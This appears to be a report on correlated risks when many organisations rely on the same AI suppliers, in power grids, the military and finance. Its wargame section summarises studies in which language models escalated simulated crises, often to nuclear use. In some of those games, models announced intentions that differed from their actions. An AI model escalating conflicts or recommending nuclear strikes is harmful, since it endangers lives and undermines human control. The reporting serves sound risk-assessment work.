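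Courts have split over Anthropic's two supply chain risk designations. In August a California judge struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government urged it to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the second designation still stands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

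An assessor can identify the dependence without deciding who is right. If every copy of a model refuses the same kind of request, every unit that relies on the model for that function loses it at the same time. A shared refusal could also stop an unlawful order everywhere, so a refusal can be either a failure or a barrier. A government ban is also a shared cause of disruption, because many contractors have to replace the same product at once. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns contractors of legal risk and disruption.

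The inventory should record which uses the supplier prohibits, how long a replacement would take, and whether anyone has tested one. CNBC reported that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, which suggests it was hard to replace at short notice. Michael now says the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities".

#### The Starlink outage

A supplier can also fail by accident. On 24 July 2025 Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, stopped working worldwide for about two and a half hours. Ukrainian forces use it to coordinate units and send video from drones. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front and that some combat missions went ahead without a video feed.

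SpaceX blamed the outage on a failure of the internal software that runs Starlink's core network. Starlink had more than 7,000 satellites, so it was well protected against losing any one of them, but they all depended on the same control software. Brovdi concluded that Ukraine needed more varied communications. A second satellite service would help, but only if units carry the equipment and have practised switching to it.

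### Weapons with old software

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that in cybersecurity tests of major US weapons under development, testers took control "relatively easily" and mostly without detection. In one test they guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some weapons used commercial software with the default password unchanged. One programme had fixed only 1 of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test.

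Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) quotes GAO's conclusion that the Pentagon probably has "an entire generation" of systems designed without enough thought for cybersecurity. The auditors also believed that the known weaknesses were a small part of the total, because testers hadn't examined every system. However, Lygaas reported for CyberScoop that one weapon kept out remote intruders, though not insiders.

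GAO's follow-up in 2021 found that the Pentagon had improved its testing and had more cybersecurity experts. But three of the five weapons contracts GAO examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. A contractor could therefore deliver an insecure weapon without breaking its contract.

The problem will take a long time to disappear. In July 2026 GAO found that the average major weapons programme takes more than 12 years to deliver, according to Army Times (2026). A typical weapon that arrives this year would therefore have started around 2014, before the 2018 report. Among office systems, GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that two of the 24 Pentagon business programmes it covered had no strategy for reducing cyber threats.

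These findings are a good reason not to give an AI operator broad access to a weapon's network, because an intruder who takes over the AI operator could send commands to every weapon the operator can reach. The findings don't show how many weapons an enemy could disable today, since the details are secret and programmes may have fixed the flaws the testers found.

AI could also help find and repair old flaws. Michael has said that Anthropic's Mythos model is particularly good at this, and the former officials cite the Pentagon's interest in it as one drawback of excluding the company. Repairs need care, though, as the National Security Agency's outage during maintenance in November showed.

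### Patriot crews and tired staff

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies objects on radar and can launch missiles automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in under two weeks.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The battery didn't detect the Tornado's identification signal, which British investigators thought had probably failed. It also lacked its usual communications link with headquarters because the equipment hadn't arrived. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising threats and covered little about false alarms.

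The next day an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar was tracking him, fired at a Patriot battery and damaged its radar. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the identification system had often performed poorly, as earlier exercises had shown, and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave some 60 Patriot units millions of chances to misidentify friendly aircraft. Even with an error rate of one in a million, two million chances would produce about two shootdowns.

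The barriers weren't independent. A crew that trusts the software will tend to accept its classification, particularly without another unit's radar picture to compare. The communications link was missing for an unrelated reason, but its absence removed a check the crew needed.

People can also misreport what a computer correctly shows. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Navy investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The case is probably the best historical argument for an AI assistant that compares crew reports with instrument readings.

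Such an assistant could be most useful at the end of a long shift. Suppose rested staff miss 1 misidentified aircraft in 50, tired staff miss 1 in 10, and the AI misses 1 in 20 at any hour. If their errors are independent, tired staff and the AI together miss only 1 in 200. There is some reason to hope for this, because the AI doesn't get tired, though bad radar data could still mislead both. If the staff come to trust the AI and stop checking, the miss rate is 1 in 20. That is better than tired staff alone but worse than rested staff working without AI. (These rates are illustrative.)

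The AI could be allowed to object to an attack but not to authorise one. Wrongly objecting to a planned air strike usually only causes a delay. But if a crew is under missile attack, a delay can kill the people they are defending.

### Escalation faster than people can intervene

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, warns of a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems start or widen a conflict before people understand what is happening. The systems could react to each other as trading programs did in the flash crash, but no authority could halt both sides the way regulators can halt trading across a market.

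Suppose each side's system answers an attack with one that is 10 per cent stronger. After one exchange, in which each side responds once, the fighting is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as intense, and after n exchanges it is 1.21ⁿ times as intense. If an exchange takes a day, leaders have a week before the fighting becomes about four times as intense. If it takes a minute, the fighting becomes about 300 times as intense during a half-hour meeting. This escalation can happen without a fault in either system, and each owner may consider a 10 per cent stronger response moderate.

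Two booksellers' pricing programs did something similar on Amazon in 2011. One set its price slightly below its rival's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's, which pushed the price of a book about flies above $23 million. The prices changed only about once a day, but nobody corrected them for weeks.

No flash war has happened, and physical limits make an extreme one less likely. Ships and aircraft take time to move, and missiles run out. Cyberattacks and air defences have fewer such limits. Faster analysis could also calm a crisis if it showed leaders that what looked like an attack was harmless. The danger is greatest when systems can respond without approval and have no fixed limit on how strongly they respond.

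### What wargames with language models have found

Rivera and colleagues ran an early test of how language models behave in a crisis. In each simulation, a single model controlled all eight invented nations, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs for each of three starting situations.

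All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent. The researchers called the work an "illustrative proof-of-concept", and all five models are now old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in 21 games. The models chose from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention that could differ from its real action. In a small share of turns, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the affected side knew.

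At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which the accident rule then escalated. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

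Other studies show how much the results depend on the set-up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. On questions about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack 8 to 23 per cent of the time, usually a threat. When researchers asked a model the same question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a launch in 93 per cent of runs when instructed to reason in English, but in 37 per cent when instructed to reason in Japanese. Allies who use the same model in different languages could therefore get conflicting advice.

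The percentages from such games can't be used to estimate how often a real crisis would turn nuclear, and critics can fairly object that the games reveal little about real command. The nations are usually invented, and no lives are at stake. Touchent's scenario was a board game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Real leaders have advisers, allies and time to reconsider. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of nuclear decisions, and Payne says nobody proposes to give those decisions to language models.

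The games are better evidence of what changes a model's advice. A staff officer could easily mention a deadline in a prompt without realising how strongly it might affect the answer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method can yet verify whether a model would escalate catastrophically in military use.

Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that calls to restrict these models are premature. Using one small model, they repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment. Instructing the model to think about de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They expect language models to help planners examine more information and run more simulations than people could alone.

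The result is encouraging, though it comes from one model and only ten runs per setting. It also means the prompt is acting as a safety barrier. If every headquarters uses the same template, one bad edit could remove that barrier everywhere, so the template needs its own entry in the inventory and a record of who can change it.

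## Stress-testing the whole and choosing what to change

The transmission company calculates that an unsafe order would get past its barriers about once every 50 years. It can't work out from those calculations how its engineers would cope if the assistant became unavailable in a storm, or whether its neighbours are counting on the same repair crews. It has to run tests to find out, at least on paper.

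### Scenarios and reverse stress tests

In a scenario test, staff take a severe but plausible shock and work out hour by hour what would fail and what they would do. The transmission company could imagine a winter storm on the day that Cloud X's region 1, which hosts both of the company's AI models, stops working. The scenario should specify the shock but not the response. If engineers are scripted to go back to giving orders by telephone, nobody learns whether they can. The company should also test a version in which the AI models keep running but give plausible wrong answers, which are much harder to notice than an outage.

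In a reverse stress test, analysts assume a collapse and work out what would have to happen to cause it. British regulators have required banks and insurers to run such tests since 2010.

Suppose the company's team starts with a city that has been without power for two days. For a blackout to last that long, engineers must be unable to reconnect the lines. They can reconnect them through the switching software, which needs the company login, or by telephoning substation staff. Many mobile phone masts have batteries for only a few hours. If the login service fails on the day of a blackout, the engineers lose the software immediately and may lose the phones by evening. The login service had looked fairly harmless in the inventory because its failure can't cause an unsafe order, but it could turn a short blackout into a long one. Satellite phones and an emergency login that works offline would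 fix this cheaply.

Reverse tests don't give probabilities, and a team free to assume anything can always reach a collapse by assuming five unrelated disasters. It is more useful to look for the smallest set of failures that would cause the collapse, then check whether they share a cause.

### Switching a provider off

A drill can test claims that people have made only on paper. The company picks a quiet day, warns its neighbours, and cuts the connection to the AI provider. This is a better test than switching off the assistant, because it also affects any other program that nobody knew depended on the provider.

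The company should measure how long engineers take to notice the problem, how long they take to issue the first order by hand, and how many safe orders they complete per hour. *When One Technology Provider Fails, How Many Banks Can Still Pay?*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes measuring banks in a similar way, by the volume and value of legitimate payments they complete during a shared outage without weakening their controls. The condition about controls matters because engineers can keep up their speed by skipping checks.

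Suppose the control room completes 30 orders an hour with the assistant and 12 by hand, and a bad storm requires 20. The company then knows that its manual fallback is fast enough in ordinary weather but not in a bad storm, when the company is most likely to need it.

Drills can cause accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its turbine could keep the cooling pumps running after a power cut. The company should therefore rehearse in a simulator first and agree in advance when to stop.

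An unplanned outage can serve as a stress test. On 20 October 2026 a "power event" disabled one of Google Cloud's three London zones for about eight hours, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. Customers of the online bank Revolut couldn't pay by card or withdraw cash for several hours, and some customers of Lloyds and HSBC couldn't log in. Any company that used the zone can now compare what happened with what it predicted in its plan.

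### Exercises for a whole sector

A company can't test its neighbours' reactions by itself. The GridEx exercise, which NERC has run every two years since 2011, brings together power companies and government agencies from across North America. Staff respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks from their usual workplaces, without touching live equipment, while executives discuss the larger decisions in a separate session.

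Losing a cloud provider has become a common scenario in exercises. More than 2,200 people took part in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX*, a US exercise about an attack on cloud resources. Finextra's *APAC regulators conduct cloud crisis management exercise* reports that Asian and Pacific financial regulators rehearsed a severe cloud outage in November 2024. EIN Presswire's *SIMEX 24* describes how British finance went further that year by practising shutting down the whole sector and restarting it.

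Holding drills at the same time can expose bottlenecks that separate drills miss. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers, and if a member bank fails, they have to sell off its positions. In November 2025, 38 clearing houses simultaneously rehearsed the failure of the same fictional member, according to EIN Presswire's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation*. In separate drills, each clearing house could assume that the surviving banks' staff were free to bid in its auction of the failed bank's positions. Power companies could similarly test a shared AI vendor by all calling its emergency line on the same morning.

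Exercises also show that firms can underestimate their shared dependencies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Ministry of Defence gave about 120 leaders a scenario with damaged subsea cables and false satellite navigation signals. Mondaq's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) reports that firms often didn't appreciate how much they depended on the same cables, satellites and public databases. *Cybersecurity Exercise*, from the US financial trade group SIFMA, describes a sector that is confident in its resilience, although some members still need to understand systemic risks better. Such summaries usually come from the organisers, who have a reason to present an exercise as a success.

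Most of these scenarios involve a service that stops, but the Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test used a scenario in which payment data became unreliable. One lesson was that firms should plan to limit the harm as well as restore the service, for example by giving credit to customers whose payments haven't arrived. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the 2026 test covers the loss of a cloud provider, with findings due in summer 2027. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the 2027 test will include a scenario with the most advanced AI models, and financial authorities plan to rehearse their response to several simultaneous AI-related incidents in December 2026.

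### The Bank of England's system-wide exercise

The Bank of England also runs an exercise for financial shocks, which it calls the system-wide exploratory scenario. Ordinary stress tests ask whether each bank would survive a fixed shock. This one asks how the firms' reactions would change the shock, and no firm passes or fails. In its final report on the first exercise, the Bank of England (2024) describes how it worked:

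1. The Bank gave about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, funds and clearing houses the same two-week scenario, in which political tensions cause sharp price falls and a hedge fund collapses.
2. Each firm calculated its losses and reported what it would do each day.
3. The Bank added up the answers, estimated the actions of firms that hadn't taken part, and checked whether the plans were compatible.
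4. It made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined actions, then asked them to reconsider.

Funds, insurers and pension schemes faced about £94 billion of margin calls. Many of them planned to raise cash through repo, which is short-term borrowing secured on bonds. The banks could have lent more, but most didn't intend to. Each plan looked sensible until the Bank compared it with the others. Firms wanted to sell British corporate bonds much faster than anyone would buy them, so prices would have had to fall rapidly. The government bond market coped, but with a little more selling, banks would have reached the limit of what they were willing to buy.

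The Bank stresses that the results aren't a forecast. They depend on what firms held on 31 October 2023, but hedge funds went from net lenders in the government bond repo market to large net borrowers within the following year. The sample also favoured large firms. The mismatched expectations are probably the most reliable result, since they don't depend much on the exact size of the shock.

A grid regulator could look for the same kind of mismatch. If five transmission companies each plan to borrow 200 repair workers from a contractor that employs 400, each plan would pass if reviewed on its own, even though together they call for 1,000 workers.

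In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that turmoil caused by AI was among the options for the Bank of England's next system-wide exercise. The story, carried by Claims Journal as *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), relies on three unnamed people. One said the Bank had decided nothing, and another said there were other options. The current exercise, on private markets, is due to finish in 2027. It already includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but that is a different danger from AI agents all selling at once.

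An exercise on AI agents would need a different method, because staff may not know what their trading agents would do in a crisis. The Bank would have to run the agents in a simulation, as it did in Project Logos, and for many more than two rounds.

### How insurers add up claims from one cause

Insurers can lose a lot of money if they underestimate shared causes. They call the problem accumulation, which means that one event produces claims on many policies.

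Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and rarely more than $130 million. Now suppose that 4,000 of the customers use one AI provider, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that hits them all, and that separate causes give every customer a 0.6 per cent chance of a claim. The average is still $100 million, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes about $4 billion. (These numbers are illustrative.)

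To estimate such losses, insurers record which customers depend on which providers and write scenarios such as a three-day cloud outage. For each scenario they apply the terms of every affected policy, including its limit and the waiting period before cover starts, and add up the payments. They then estimate how often each scenario would happen. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year of losses expected only once in 200 years.

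The method is fairly well established for hurricanes, where insurers have long records and know where the houses are. Cyber insurers have much less data. After the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that large US companies had lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of it. The method is harder still to apply to AI, because customers often don't know which base model they use.

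The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a single AI mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

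The exclusions are good evidence that insurers find the risk hard to price, but much weaker evidence that the risk is large, because insurers also worry about ordinary lawsuits over copyright or bad advice, and some sell cover specifically for AI errors. Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of public utilities such as the power grid, so many businesses would be uninsured against a blackout whether or not AI caused it.

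### Comparing remedies for the transmission company

The company has 20 unsafe proposals a year, three barriers that each miss 1 in 100, and a β of 0.1. It can compare its options with the same formula as before:

| Change | One unsafe order gets through in about |
|---|---|
| None | 50 years |
| Add a fourth barrier with the same dependencies | 50 years |
| Halve β to 0.05 | 100 years |
| Make every barrier ten times more reliable | 500 years |
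| Give the power-flow check its own data | 4,600 years |

Making every barrier ten times more reliable cuts the risk only tenfold, because a tenth of each barrier's misses still have a shared cause. Giving the power-flow check its own data cuts the risk much more. The AI reviewer and the human approver still share a β of 0.1, so the probability that both miss an unsafe order is 0.00108. The power-flow check then misses 1 in 100 of those orders, so the probability that an unsafe order gets past all three is 0.0000108, or about one such order every 4,600 years.

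This assumes that the check now fails independently of the other two barriers. Meters on the lines would reveal that line C is out of service, but they wouldn't reveal an error in the line limits. If the company's records wrongly allow 600 MW on a line that can carry only 500, the check and the approver could both pass an order that overloads it. What matters is how many of the orders that the other two barriers miss also get past the check:

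| Share of those orders that the check misses too | One unsafe order gets through in about |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 4,600 years |
| 5% | 930 years |
| 10% | 460 years |
| 50% | 93 years |
| 93% (as now) | 50 years |

The separate data are the better remedy if this share is below about 9 per cent. The company could be 95 per cent confident that the share is that low if the check caught 33 such orders in a row. But such orders are rare, so engineers would have to create them by planting old topology entries, misleading manuals and wrong limits. The test would therefore cover only the errors they thought of.

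The company shouldn't simply combine the two best remedies on paper. The formula would then give one unsafe order in about 500,000 years, but at that level, errors nobody has modelled would almost certainly matter more.

### What the remedies cost

The separate data need maintenance, and the check will block some safe orders when a faulty meter disagrees with the database. If it wrongly blocks 2 per cent of 5,000 orders a year, engineers must resolve 100 extra delays. That seems acceptable here, but the other common remedies have drawbacks that are easier to overlook.

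#### A second provider

A second provider helps against outages. If each of two providers is unavailable for about nine hours a year and they fail independently, both are down together for about 30 seconds a year. If a tenth of the outages have a shared cause, both are down together for about 53 minutes. The second provider may rent the same cloud or resell the same base model, in which case the company pays for two services and gains little protection. After October's Google outage, Scott Dawson of the payments firm DECTA asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure. The contract should name the base model and the cloud region, and require notice before either changes.

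#### Staggered updates

Staggering an update leaves the second server vulnerable for longer. Suppose the delay is three days, 1 fix in 200 has a fault that appears within that time, and a faulty fix on both servers would do as much harm as a successful attack. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is below about 0.17 per cent a day. The chance is probably below that for most flaws, but not for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. The company could stagger updates by default and install the most urgent ones everywhere at once after a quick test.

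This choice will come up more often. In July the Bank of England said better AI would likely require financial firms to update their software more often, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

#### Manual fallback

People lose skills they don't use. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. The transmission company could run one shift a month without the assistant. Those shifts would be slower and might need an extra engineer, so managers will want to cancel them when staff are short.

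The fallback also has to be separate from whatever has failed. In November 2026 British regulators proposed guidance under which financial firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, without relying on backups that an attacker may have corrupted, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026). Breeden had argued in October that banks need such options for their core services because they can't assume they will keep attackers out, as Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reported.

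#### Narrower access

If the assistant may only advise, an engineer has to enter each order by hand. At three minutes an order, the 20 orders in a stormy hour would occupy one engineer for the full hour. The delay can also be dangerous, since an overloaded line may fail before the order is entered. The company could keep the faster process for lines that carry little load and require manual entry for those whose loss could start a cascade.

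### When every company makes the same safe choice

A remedy that makes one company safer can make the sector less safe. Nicholas Beale and colleagues showed this for banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). A bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money over several investments. If every bank spreads its money in the same way, they all hold the same investments and tend to fail together.

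In a simple example, two banks can each put money into two independent investments. Each investment has a 9 per cent chance of a moderate loss in a year and a 1 per cent chance of an extreme one. Either kind of loss ruins a bank that has put everything into that investment. A bank that has split its money between the two survives one moderate loss, but two moderate losses or one extreme loss will ruin it.

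| | Each bank chooses a different investment | Both banks split their money |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 2.8% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 2.8% |

Splitting is better for each bank, but it makes a joint failure nearly three times as likely. In this example, splitting is worse for society if two failures together cost more than ten times as much as one. Beale and colleagues assume that the cost grows faster than the number of failures, because an economy can absorb one failed bank much more easily than many. They suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from one another.

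The same applies to AI suppliers. Suppose two neighbouring transmission companies can choose between an AI assistant with a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each year and one with a 2 per cent chance. If both buy the better one, and its failures affect every company using it, they fail together in 1 per cent of years. If one buys the other product, they fail together in only 0.02 per cent of years, although a failure at one of them becomes more likely. Using different products is better if a joint failure does more than about three times as much harm as a single one, which is plausible for neighbours that rely on each other in emergencies. Neither company has a reason to choose the worse product, so a regulator might have to let whichever company buys it recover the extra cost from its customers.

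### What the law requires

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Their makers must manage risks throughout each system's life, build in logging and human oversight, and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Companies that use these systems must monitor how they work, keep the logs for at least six months, and assign trained people to oversee them. If a system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, its maker must report it within two days of learning of it.

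These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already on the market by that date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a company could run an older assistant for years without having to comply.

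It isn't clear whether the transmission company's assistant would count as a safety component. Its errors could endanger people and property, which is a reason to include it, but the vendor could argue that it only prepares decisions for an engineer. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and its high-risk list doesn't mention trading. The power grid is therefore the only one of the three sectors assessed here where these duties are likely to matter much.

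Even where they apply, the duties mainly concern one AI system at a time. A vendor could comply fully while selling the same assistant to every transmission company in Europe. Other laws fill part of this gap. The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies in energy and other sectors to manage cybersecurity risks from their direct suppliers, and NERC has a similar standard for control systems in North America. In finance, DORA and Britain's rules for critical third parties apply directly to some of the shared providers.

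*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that regulators need to cover the whole AI supply chain. Until they do, complying with the law is weak evidence that a company has dealt with correlated risk.

### Checking somebody else's assessment

A board member or regulator who receives a finished assessment can learn a lot from a few questions:

- Does it name the base model, cloud region and data source behind every barrier, and admit which ones are unknown?
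- Does it record what each AI system's credentials allow, or only what the system is supposed to do?
- Wherever it multiplies probabilities, does it give evidence that the failures are independent? Would the decision change if β were 0.1?
- Did anyone test the AI reviewer on mistakes that the assistant really made?
- Does it treat storms, market panics and deliberate attacks separately from ordinary days?
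- Does it consider AI that keeps running and gives wrong answers, as well as AI that stops?
- When did staff last work without the AI system, and how much did they get done?
- Which other companies would fail on the same day, and does this company's plan rely on their help?
- Which model versions does it cover, and what change would require a new assessment?
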